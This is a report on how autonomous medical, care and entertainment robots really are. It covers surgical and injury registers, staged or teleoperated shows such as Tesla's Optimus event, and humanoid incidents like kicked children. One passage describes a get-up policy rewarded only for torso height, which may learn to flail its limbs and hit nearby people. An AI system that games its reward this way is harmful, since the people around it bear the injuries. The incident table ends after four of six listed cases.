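Remote surgery may eventually lead to more autonomy. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that guide thin tubes (catheters) through blood vessels. Surgeons mostly teleoperate these robots, which add cost and time without clear benefits for patients. The researchers conclude that the expense would be justified only if the robots had some autonomy. They propose that a robot steer through the most difficult stretches by itself and pause when it detects a fault, while a distant specialist supervises instead of teleoperating. Staff beside the patient would learn when and how to intervene. A patient having a stroke in a rural hospital might then get treatment sooner.

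### Delivery, rehabilitation and care robots

Surgical clearance records don't cover the robots that patients are more likely to meet in a corridor or a therapy room. A delivery robot that plans its own route is more autonomous on its journey than a da Vinci is in an operation, even though its job is much simpler. People still have to load and unload it, and help it if a bed blocks the corridor or a lift doesn't come. A count of completed deliveries would not show how often it needs that help. A delivery robot stuck with a tray of medicines can usually wait, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut leaves the surgeon with an urgent problem.

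*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots in imaging, rehabilitation, surgery and outpatient care. Most still work in narrow settings, follow fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician. In rehabilitation, the robot and the patient often move the same limb together. Sensors can pick up muscle signals that indicate what the patient is trying to do, and the motors can give way when the patient resists. The robot, the patient and the therapist therefore share control, and a scale that divides the work between one surgeon and one machine doesn't fit well.

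In these settings, nurses and therapists do more than stand ready to stop the robot. They position the patient, watch for discomfort and supply details that the robot's sensors miss. A care robot may be able to remind someone to take a pill without a nurse's help, but a nurse has to notice that the person is too drowsy to swallow it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues want developers to report how often clinicians override or change what a robot proposes, and how well the system recovers from failures. Like intervention counts in factories, override counts would be ambiguous on their own, so they would be most useful alongside patients' outcomes.

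## Robots in entertainment: what is scripted, what is steered and what is learned

Entertainment is the largest use of humanoid robots and the one where autonomy is hardest to judge, because the audience of a good show can't see how it works. In the best-documented cases, the robot balances itself while people decide what it does and when, either in advance by writing a script or live with a controller.

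### How a humanoid learns a routine

Engineers usually begin a robot's dance or kung fu routine by recording a human performer's movements as a series of body positions, many per second.

The next step, called retargeting, fits the recording to the robot. A humanoid has different proportions from a dancer, so copying the dancer's joint angles directly could push its feet through the floor. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) describes a method in which software reshapes a virtual human body to resemble the robot, then adjusts the body's pose to match. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) reports that the result can still contain sliding feet, limbs that pass through the body and physically impossible movements. Some methods also need manual adjustments for each movement. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) describes a system that processes up to 9,156 frames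 a second. At that speed, retargeting a three-minute dance recorded at 30 frames a second takes less than a second.

A learned policy then practises the movement in a simulator by trial and error. Grandia, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character*, describe this stage for a small two-legged Disney robot. Artists animated its movements, so there was no human recording, but the principle is the same. At every step the policy receives a score:

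reward = imitation + smoothness + survival

One part of the imitation score is exp(−200 × d²), where d is the torso's horizontal distance from its target in metres. It equals 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 at 5 centimetres and 0.14 at 10. The smoothness term penalises jerky or forceful movements. The survival term adds 20 points for every step until the head or torso touches the ground, which ends the attempt. Without this term, a policy that mostly incurred penalties could score better by falling early.

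The researchers also push the simulated robot at random and vary its weight and the floor's friction, so the policy learns to recover from disturbances that are not in the choreography. The policy sometimes learns the wrong movement. While practising a jump, the robot tended to keep its toes on the ground until the researchers put more emphasis on lifting its feet at the right time.

Training one policy takes about two days on a single graphics card. The researchers then freeze the policy and load it onto the robot, which doesn't keep learning during performances. An operator starts the routine. The robot can take an extra step to avoid a fall, but it can't switch to a different dance on its own.

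### Theme-park characters

Disney's two-legged robot is 66 centimetres tall and weighs 15.4 kilograms. In public, each robot has its own operator, who controls it with a portable games console. One joystick directs the robot's gaze, and the other changes its posture or, when it walks, its speed and direction. Buttons trigger short animations such as a nod.

Much of the performance needs no steering. A looped background animation makes the robot blink and move its antennas even when the operator does nothing. The operator starts a jump or a tantrum but cannot change it while it runs. One minute of the show can therefore combine scripted animation, steering by the operator and a learned policy.

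Grandia and colleagues report about ten hours of public operation without a fall. That is a good result for a walking robot, but ten hours is about as long as a theme park is open in one day.

A later Disney robot, described by Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, is a walking version of the snowman from the film *Frozen*. A person puppeteers it remotely too, but its learned policy has an extra job. Small motors in Olaf's slim neck support a heavy head, and in early experiments they often overheated. The researchers gave the policy the motors' temperatures and penalised it whenever this condition failed:

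rate of heating ≤ γ × (maximum temperature − current temperature)

Here γ is a positive constant. The closer a motor gets to its temperature limit, the more slowly it is allowed to heat up, and at the limit it is not allowed to heat up at all. When the neck is hot, the robot may therefore follow the puppeteer's head commands less exactly, which is a very small decision it makes without its operator.

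### Dance, martial arts and fashion shows

The best-known stage for humanoids is the Spring Festival Gala, which Chinese state television broadcasts at the Lunar New Year. *Singing, dancing & outperforming* (The News International, 2026) reports that sixteen Unitree humanoids danced with people at the 2025 gala. CGTN recalled a year later that they had needed human help to leave the stage. In 2026 Unitree's robots did flips and handled martial-arts props. CGTN, itself a state broadcaster, called this proof that the industry had moved from pre-programmed "puppets" to autonomous machines.

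Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), a press release, calls the show the world's first "fully autonomous" martial-arts performance by a group of humanoids. But Unitree also describes a central control system that kept dozens of robots in sync. The robots' own task was to work out where they were, hundreds of times a second, and correct their positions as they moved. These corrections matter because a robot moving at the top speed of 4 metres a second is 40 centimetres out of place if it is a tenth of a second late.

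IDC's *Beyond the Performance* (2026) more accurately describes the robots as moving autonomously through a routine that people had largely programmed and choreographed for the event. Unitree's claim is defensible if "fully autonomous" means that nobody steered the robots during the show. CGTN's contrast with pre-programmed machines is not defensible, because the 2026 routine was also planned in advance.

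The stage also makes the routine easier for the robots to perform. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* points to the flat, high-friction floor, the preset lighting and the exact timing with the music. It also mentions that the robots may have been remotely controlled, but a stored routine is a much simpler way to keep dozens of robots synchronized.

AgiBot held its own hour-long gala in Shanghai on 8 February 2026, with more than 200 robots. AGIBOT (2026) called the programme "fully led by humanoid robots". The robots danced, boxed, walked a runway in synchronised fashion routines and performed card tricks with human magicians, according to Fox News' *China's robotics giant puts 200 robots to the test*. They also lip-synced ballads. Fox News saw progress in the comedy sketches because the robots responded to one another and stayed on cue. Recorded dialogue with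 fixed timing would look the same to the audience, so the sketches are poor evidence that the robots understood each other.

Humanoids now also appear in other people's shows. China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026) reported that six Unitree G1 robots joined the singer Wang Leehom at a concert in Chengdu. Eight Unitree robots performed with a Chinese dance crew in the 2026 final of *America's Got Talent*. In *As humanoid robots grow more capable, what sets human performers apart?* (Li and Li, 2026), the crew's choreographer, Fang Zhenghua, said that robots can become "creative partners on stage".

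### Robot fights

A fight can't follow a complete script, because each robot has to respond to an opponent. People chose the moves in most of the fights for which there is a clear account of who was in control.

The American company REK staged three fights between humanoids in San Francisco on 20 November 2026, before about 200 spectators. According to Łysoń (2026), in *Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler*, operators beside the ring decided where the robots went, which way they attacked and when they struck, while AI-assisted software handled balance and posture. Players of fighting video games also choose moves without having to control balance, but a real robot can fall. One fighter could not get up after a kick and left the ring on a stretcher after about 90 seconds.

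REK had also put a person in the ring on 18 September, when the influencer Frankie LaPenna, in protective equipment, fought a six-foot EngineAI T800. T3's *When UFC and Robot Wars collide* makes clear that the robot was under remote control, so another person was making its decisions. Five days later California's athletic commission ordered REK to stop holding fights between humans and robots without the proper permits, but robot-against-robot fights continued.

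People also directed the robots at a boxing tournament in Singapore. Fakti's *First boxing tournament with humanoid robots in Singapore* quotes a martial-arts instructor who found the human control one of the most interesting parts, because a badly chosen punch exposes the robot to an immediate counter-attack.

It is less clear who or what controlled the robots at the Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend, a tournament that EngineAI launched in Shenzhen on 16 July 2026. All 32 teams used the T800. Sherman (2026), in *Humanoid robot keeps fighting, even after his block was knocked off!*, reports that the teams wrote the software that determined how their robots performed. This software might have chosen the punches or only carried out an operator's commands. Zhang (2026), in *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*, quotes EngineAI's founder on "millisecond-level intelligent decision-making"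 but does not say whether anyone held a controller.

One robot kept punching after it lost its head and the sensors in it. The organisers presented this as proof of durability. It also suggests that the robot did not need its head sensors to punch, perhaps because a person or a stored sequence controlled its moves, or because it had other sensors in its torso.

### Rented robots and talking toys

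Shops and event organisers can hire a humanoid by the day. The Future Era store in Shenzhen charges 5,000 to 20,000 yuan ($700 to $2,800), according to Mint's *Humanoid robot dancing to Michael Jackson's Billie Jean falls mid-performance in China*. Customers can get the robot in less than ten days.

The fall in Mint's headline happened at the store itself and illustrates that a robot can recover its balance without registering what tripped it. The robot stumbled over a step, regained its balance, kept dancing and then crashed at the same spot, and an employee dragged it off the stage. A robot that had noticed the step would probably have avoided it the second time, while a stored routine would lead it back there. The same limitation is more serious when spectators stand within reach, and performing robots have hit people.

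With talking toys built on language models, people have less control over the content. Such a toy typically sends the child's speech to the model and plays the answer aloud. The developer can set instructions and filters, but nobody writes each reply in advance or chooses it live. A toy that only talks is not an AI-aided robot, since it does not move. Its main danger is an unsuitable answer, and an emergency stop can't undo one the child has already heard.

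Some humanoids combine both kinds of control. Fox News says AgiBot's small X2 series is designed for natural conversation and expressive movement. A visitor who has an unscripted chat with such a robot might easily assume that its gestures and dances are unscripted too.

### The Tesla bartenders

The best-documented case of undisclosed teleoperation is Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, where Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report in The Star, cites people familiar with the matter who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, but that the robots walked by themselves using AI.

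Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had asked for the robots about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. Musk did not mention the remote operation in his webcast remarks. He told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and serve drinks.

A video apparently from the event shows a robot bartender saying it was "assisted by a human", but the investor Gene Munster said he had been "fooled". After the reports, Tesla posted a video promoting the robot's abilities, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

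Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but the video and the guests' accounts support them, so the evidence about that evening is good. The event also affected how people interpreted a fall in December 2025, when an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports speculation that the robot was copying an operator taking off a headset. This is plausible because Tesla has used headsets and motion-capture suits to train its robots, but the cause of the fall is unknown.

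Musk has also said that nobody was controlling the Optimus robot that did kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere in October 2025. He may well be right, since a robot can perform a rehearsed fight without an operator.

### Why audiences overrate autonomy

People watching Disney's robots could easily mistake the operator's perception and social skills for the robot's own. Audiences often did not notice the operator, and bystanders asked, "can the robot really see me?" The robot turned towards people at the right moment because the operator could see them.

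Some people who noticed the puppeteer were distracted or found the character less believable. A show's producers therefore have an artistic reason to keep the operator out of sight, even if they do not want to deceive anyone about the technology.

People also judge robots by human standards. A person who can do a backflip can carry a tray through a crowd, but for a robot the backflip may be easier, because it can practise the same movement in simulation for as long as necessary, whereas every crowd is different.

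Companies do little to correct these impressions. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers and found that in five, the maker did not say whether the robot was acting by itself. In three others, all from Figure, the maker said that it was. The sample is tiny, the site is little known, and a missing label does not mean that a person was steering the robot.

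### Publicity as the main source

Shows have no equivalent of the FDA's clearance records, so nobody can look up who controls the robots. Research on live performances is also scarce. Disney's papers are unusually open about the puppeteer, but Disney's own staff wrote them. The papers are mainly about engineering and include only a few sentences about the audience.

Most other accounts come from companies or from news reports that repeat their claims. The companies have a lot to gain from emphasising what their robots did alone and saying little about the people at the controls. Less than three weeks after the 2025 gala, Unitree's founder received an invitation to a symposium chaired by President Xi Jinping, and both Unitree and AgiBot were preparing to sell shares to the public.

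Accounts of REK's fights are more credible on this point because REK has less reason to hide its operators. It is developing a video game whose best players can qualify to steer the real robots, so human control is part of what it sells. Other organisers could easily settle most doubts by publishing how many operators a show had, what each one controlled and how often they had to intervene.

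## Injury and malfunction registers: what systematic records show

Companies choose which robots to show the public, but the law often requires them to report serious accidents. The resulting registers are the best source on how robots injure people because they include cases that companies would be unlikely to advertise. They are much less useful for judging autonomy, because officials designed them to record injuries and faulty devices. None of the registers below has a field for how autonomous a robot was or whether it used AI.

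### Deaths and injuries at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, news reports and official investigations. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

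Most people survive accidents with robots, and other records cover those cases. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyses severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines insurance claims made to cover medical costs and lost wages, most of them for minor injuries.

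| Study | Record | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Mobile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 17% |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US severe-injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 | 30% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio insurance claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | 6% |

(In the other 75 Ohio claims, the type of robot was unclear.)

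Fixed robots account for most cases in all three records. Mobile robots have their largest share in the most recent record, perhaps because more of them were in use by then. Severe accidents with fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

The totals depend heavily on what researchers count as a robot. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne worked, put the number of robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 at 61, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne found 41 over a longer period, but believes that figure may be too low because some descriptions had little detail and the search left out terms such as "manipulator".

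### What the workers were doing

At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance of the robot. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs bring people within reach of an arm that normally works behind a fence.

Layne also cites investigations of how these accidents happen. One worker was standing on a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine automatically began its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker. Both machines may have moved exactly as programmed, even though the workers did not expect it. Cutting the power and locking it off beforehand would have helped, whereas a more capable AI model might not have.

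Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured workers. About 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was in operation. Most of the accidents during operation involved irregular tasks, such as removing a stray object without properly stopping the robot.

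Lee, Shin and Lim attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous area. They suspect that heavy workloads and tight deadlines caused much of it. If so, telling workers to be careful will achieve little as long as stopping the robot puts them behind schedule. The researchers also examined three risk assessments from large electronics manufacturers and found that all three covered physical hazards but left out stress and the organisation of work.

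In many of the Ohio claims, the robot did not hit anyone. Workers strained themselves in 222 cases, for example while lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and fell, slipped or tripped in 114. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. These injuries are not evidence of robots getting out of control.

Temporary staff may be at particular risk. Employees of temporary-work agencies filed 114 of the Ohio claims, 98 of them in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often don't know the workplace well and receive too little safety training. This is some evidence of unmanaged spread, although the study does not compare the injury rates of temporary and permanent staff.

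### Why there is no reliable rate per robot

None of these studies calculates how many injuries occur per robot. The number of deaths in Layne's study stayed fairly steady, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in American factories also rose sharply, deaths per robot fell. But a rate per robot would still be a poor measure of danger, because a hundred fenced robots that nobody approaches may be safer than one that a technician has to unjam every day. A better measure would be:

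risk = injuries ÷ hours that people spend within the robots' reach

Employers seldom have a reason to record those hours.

In Ohio, the yearly number of robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some companies. Comparing 2001 with 2020 may also exaggerate the improvement, because many factories closed temporarily in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

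Suresh and colleagues also cite research on developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after industries introduced robots and fell later as safety rules took effect. The early rise is consistent with the fear that robots are spreading without proper management, but the later fall suggests that the problem can be temporary.

German accident insurers counted an average of 276 minor and seven severe accidents a year involving industrial robots, automatic machines and transfer lines combined between 2005 and 2012, according to Uni Kassel's *Robotik und KI*. These made up about 0.03% of all work accidents. This share doesn't measure the risk of working beside a robot, because most Germans never did so.

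### The dispute over automated warehouses

Amazon claims that robots make its warehouses safer, and unions deny it. The studies above can't settle this dispute because they count only accidents in which the record mentions a robot. The dispute is about all injuries in a building, including sore backs and shoulders that nobody would report as robot accidents.

There is evidence for ways robots could either reduce or increase injuries. A robot that brings shelves to a worker reduces walking and carrying, and a German study cited by Suresh and colleagues found that exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. But the robot can also deliver work faster, so the worker bends and reaches more often in an hour. In Ohio, claims for strain and overexertion around robots cost an average of about $10,100, nearly twice as much as claims for being hit, caught or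 crushed. Neither finding is specific to warehouses.

American companies and their critics can compare warehouses with a standard injury rate:

rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A higher rate in automated warehouses would support the unions, but higher quotas, more new employees or more careful record-keeping there could also explain it. A lower rate would support Amazon, with similar reservations. The fairest test would be to follow the same warehouses before and after the robots arrived, record the work pace, and count strains separately from collisions.

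The Ohio data are especially weak on this point. Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities, and another 58 from wholesale and retail. Most very large employers insure themselves, so their accidents are missing from the data.

### Surgical robots from 2000 to 2013

The FDA collects reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report adverse events, while doctors and patients may choose to. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a malfunction that hurt nobody can still qualify if it could cause death or injury if it happened again.

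The largest study of these reports, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), is now mainly of historical interest. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched the database with software and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths was fairly constant, at about 83.4 per 100,000 operations.

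Most of these events involved the da Vinci, whose instruments the surgeon steers throughout the operation. They therefore show how teleoperated surgery can go wrong, but provide very little evidence about robots that make their own decisions.

Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients in 1,557 cases, and instruments produced sparks or had damaged covers in 1,111. Another 1,078 reports described "unintended" operation of an instrument and included 52 injuries and two deaths. Some of these reports described movements that the surgeon had not commanded, but the category also includes instruments that did not work or that the system failed to recognise, so the number of uncommanded movements is unknown.

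In 536 reports, the robot detected a fault and put itself into a safe state. A safety function should do this, but it can leave the surgeon without a working robot in the middle of an operation. In 330 of these cases, the team switched to a non-robotic method. In another report, an electronic component failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of switching methods, the operation became very long, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues conclude that such events often have several causes, including poor training in handling technical faults.

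A report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. The researchers reviewed 86 death reports from before 2013. The people who filed them attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's health or medical history and six to mistakes by staff. The other 27 reports gave no usable information on the cause. Malfunctions were much more common among the injuries, accounting for 254 of the 410 the researchers reviewed.

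The rates are also uncertain because many events go unreported. Hospitals that published their own figures reported malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in the FDA's database. Changes in reporting can also distort trends. The total number of reports jumped in 2013, after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and the press began to question the safety of robotic surgery. The rate of injuries and deaths did not jump with it.

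Even a complete count would need careful interpretation. Reported deaths were about nine times as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (52.2 versus 5.7 per 100,000 operations). Those operations are riskier with or without a robot, and surgeons had less practice doing them with robots.

### More recent medical records

In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) still rely on the 2000–2013 counts. They also review 61 American malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021, most of which concerned human error rather than a faulty device. But court cases are a biased sample, because patients are more likely to sue when they know what went wrong and can afford a lawyer.

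*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 to train software to sort such reports. Li and colleagues classed 2,084 of them (46%) as involving harm to a patient, compared with about 14% in the earlier study. They evidently used only a selection of reports, since Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 on surgical robots for 2013 alone. The higher percentage therefore does not show that surgery became more dangerous.

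Most hip replacement robots guide or restrict the surgeon's tool. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 77 mentioned an injury to the patient. More than half of the reported events were hardware failures, most often a broken handle or platform used to hammer the artificial socket into place.

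Only 12 events were unexpected robot movements, and in eight of them the surgeon abandoned the robot and finished by hand. In another 18, the tool that hollows out the hip socket went outside the boundary the robot should have enforced. The software also made errors that involved no unexpected movement. It did not match the patient's anatomy in seven cases and confused forward and backward tilt in five.

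The reports show that surgeons can often take over, but not how often they need to. Graefe and colleagues could not calculate a rate, and the FDA warns against using the database to do so. The 12 unexpected movements could be the only ones in tens of thousands of operations, or a small fraction of a total that mostly went unreported.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Only one of these medical studies focuses on AI, and it includes few machines that move. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 692 were for radiology and 664 were software only, so a typical device in the study helps doctors interpret a scan.

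Makers recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. A surgical robot with AI would belong to the first group, but so would a scanner, and the hardware may have had defects unrelated to AI.

Devices without a clinical study were also recalled more often (7.8%) than devices with one (2.6%), which gives limited support to the concern about clearing new AI features for surgical robots without testing them on patients. When Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between devices, they found only limited evidence that missing information about clinical studies was associated with recalls. The estimated risk was 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52.

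Problems with how people used the device had been reported at some point for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other type of problem. Ren and colleagues say that these problems triggered recalls most often, but a report of a usage problem does not prove that the problem led to the recall.

### Which failures leave a record

Registers are best at revealing unintended movements, but even for these, a record may not show whether the robot moved by mistake or followed its program while a technician was in the way.

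Registers are less informative about failures to stop. For example, in the first known robot death in the United States, in 1979, a robot arm struck a car-factory worker and continued working, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes. The robot should have stopped, but it may never have received a stop command. To distinguish a failed stop command from a missing one, investigators need to know whether anybody pressed the stop button and how long the robot took to respond.

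A register could easily list an outside takeover of a robot as an ordinary malfunction if nobody examined the robot's software and network. If a care robot made an unsafe choice and gave a patient the wrong pills, the hospital might record a medication error and blame the supervising nurse.

When a worker supervises robots in name only, any resulting accident is also likely to be recorded as human error. The Korean category of "unsafe behaviour" does not distinguish a careless worker from one who had too many robots to watch.

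Injury records have no standard category for robots, which is a small piece of evidence that their spread is unmanaged. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how investigators in Washington State still find robot-related injuries by searching records for keywords, and it calls for a standard classification. Layne reported in 2023 that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. Codes would make the injuries easier to count, but they would not show how autonomous a robot was unless the report also stated whether it was following a fixed program, running a learned policy or under a person's control. Suresh and colleagues also recommend recording the model number, which would let investigators look for the same fault in other robots.

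The existing studies are also too old to be much use for assessing humanoids. Layne's data end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe-injury reports in 2022, well before makers began shipping thousands of humanoids a year. Many of those humanoids now perform for the public. If a dancing robot hits a spectator, the injury may not appear in any of these registers, because the spectator is neither an employee nor a patient.

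## Single incidents with humanoid robots: what videos and lawsuits show

Injuries that the registers miss, such as those of spectators at a show, mostly become known through phone videos, news reports and lawsuits. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how much these sources show about who or what controlled the robot, what went wrong and how serious the injury was. In one, a person was steering the robot when it kicked a child, and another may have been an advertisement.

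### The kick in the nose

In a video from China that circulated in February 2026, a Unitree G1 loses its balance in front of a crowd. A man, apparently its operator, tries to grab it before it tips over. The robot falls, thrashes its limbs and hits him in the nose, making it bleed.

The best-known explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video on 18 February, according to Futurism. Chen wrote that Unitree's robot is trained "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and mentioned heavy bleeding and a possible fracture. He says he works for Booster Robotics, a Unitree competitor, so he may have a motive to criticise Unitree's robots.

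The mechanism he proposes is easy to reconstruct. Like a dance policy, a policy for getting up learns by trial and error in a simulator. A simple version of its score could be:

reward = height of the torso − w × effort

Here w determines how heavily the training penalises effort. If w is small, the policy scores higher by swinging the robot's arms and legs hard, because the momentum gets the torso off the floor sooner. If the simulator contains only a robot and a floor, the training never penalises kicking somebody. Policies of this kind often receive joint angles and tilt but no camera images, so the real robot would make the same movements with a man kneeling beside it. Holding on to the robot could even make things worse, since the policy would keep moving its limbs to get it up.

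Chen's explanation is plausible. Futurism notes that G1s in other videos often thrash after falling, though not always. But Chen's post contains no logs or training details, and a balance policy that had never been trained for lying on the ground might thrash similarly. If Chen is right, engineers need to change the score or make the robot wait for a command before it gets up. If the cause is an untrained balance policy, they need to make the robot detect the fall and switch the policy off.

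It is also unclear whether anyone pressed a stop button. Cutting the power makes a standing humanoid collapse, but this one was already on the ground. Nobody commanded the kick, so it was an unintended movement. If Chen is right, it was also close to an unsafe choice, because the policy was doing what its training had rewarded.

### Two children kicked at close range

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid in a blue clown wig performed martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Its spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen, and he crouched in pain. His mother said he was not seriously hurt, according to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. She also complained that staff reacted slowly, NDTV reported. Many children were watching from close by with no solid barrier in front of them, according to 凤凰网's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026),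 a report by the magazine China Newsweek.

The robot was probably a G1. The AI Incident Database lists teleoperation among the technologies allegedly involved, but gives no details of who steered the robot or triggered the kick. It treats the cause as unknown. Most likely, the kick was part of the routine and the boy was within reach. If so, the robot moved as intended, and the mistake was letting children stand that close.

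A similar accident at a science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, is much better documented. On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten group stood around a Unitree robot. The robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She needed three stitches and lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

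The museum blamed the operator, an employee of the contractor Anda, for misjudging the safe distance and operating the robot wrongly. It said the robot was still in a training phase and was not giving a scheduled public show, which does not explain why small children were standing around it. The girl's mother said there was no barrier, warning line or attendant. The family says it has repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, training records and the robot's logs but has not received them. The logs might show whether the operator selected the kick or pressed the wrong button.

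City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reported that Anda offered 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) in humanitarian assistance on top of medical costs, while the family wanted 150,000 yuan. A lawyer consulted by 紫牛新闻 thought that Anda would in principle be liable for its employee's mistake, but that the museum still had its own duty to protect visitors even though it had hired a contractor.

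The robot in Xiangyang was not acting on its own, and more autonomy might have helped if it had let the robot detect a child and stop itself from kicking. Both accidents are consistent with robots spreading without proper management. A park manager told China Newsweek that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that operators do not know what level of safety counts as compliant.

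### Robots that moved towards people

At a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, a full-size Unitree H1 humanoid moved suddenly towards a spectator who had held out a hand. *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes this to "a programming or sensor error". Those are two different causes, so the diagnosis is little more than a guess. A stumble could look much the same, because a two-legged robot that tips forward has to step forward to stay upright. The entry does not mention an injury or establish whether anyone was steering the robot.

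A year later, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and moved towards the crowd. It knocked over and bruised an elderly person in the front row, according to China Newsweek. Because the robot left a preset path, this is a clearer case of unintended movement than the Tianjin incident. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the robot lost track of its position, slipped or received a wrong command.

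The most famous of the six videos is also the least reliable. It is security footage from September 2026, recorded in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. A customer offers a robot his hand, gets no response and pushes its shoulder. An employee then seems to touch the robot's back. The robot takes up a fighting stance and kicks towards the customer until staff restrain it.

Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* traced the footage to an Instagram account, probably the shop's, that regularly posts comic videos of the robot. The reporter thought the footage was real but probably staged, partly because a woman behind the counter hardly reacts. The shop joked that the robot was undergoing an "emotional restart" and that the customer might have got a new iPhone, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*.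 Nobody was hurt.

Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, suggests that the robot may have been trying to regain its balance after the push. This explanation fits some of the arm and leg movements, but not the timing. A balance controller has to react within a fraction of a second, whereas this robot paused before it moved again. The pause and the fighting stance fit a stored routine better, and the employee's hand on the robot's back could have triggered that routine.

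| Incident | Who or what was in control | Injury | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, Tianjin, February 2025 | Unknown | None reported | Unintended movement |
| Unitree robot, Xiangyang, November 2025 | A staff member with a remote control | Four lost teeth, three stitches | Unmanaged spread |
| G1, nose injury, February 2026 | Probably a learned policy after the fall | Bleeding nose, possible fracture | Unintended movement, perhaps an unsafe choice |
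| Humanoid, Chengdu, February 2026 | Apparently a preset routine | Bruising | Unintended movement |
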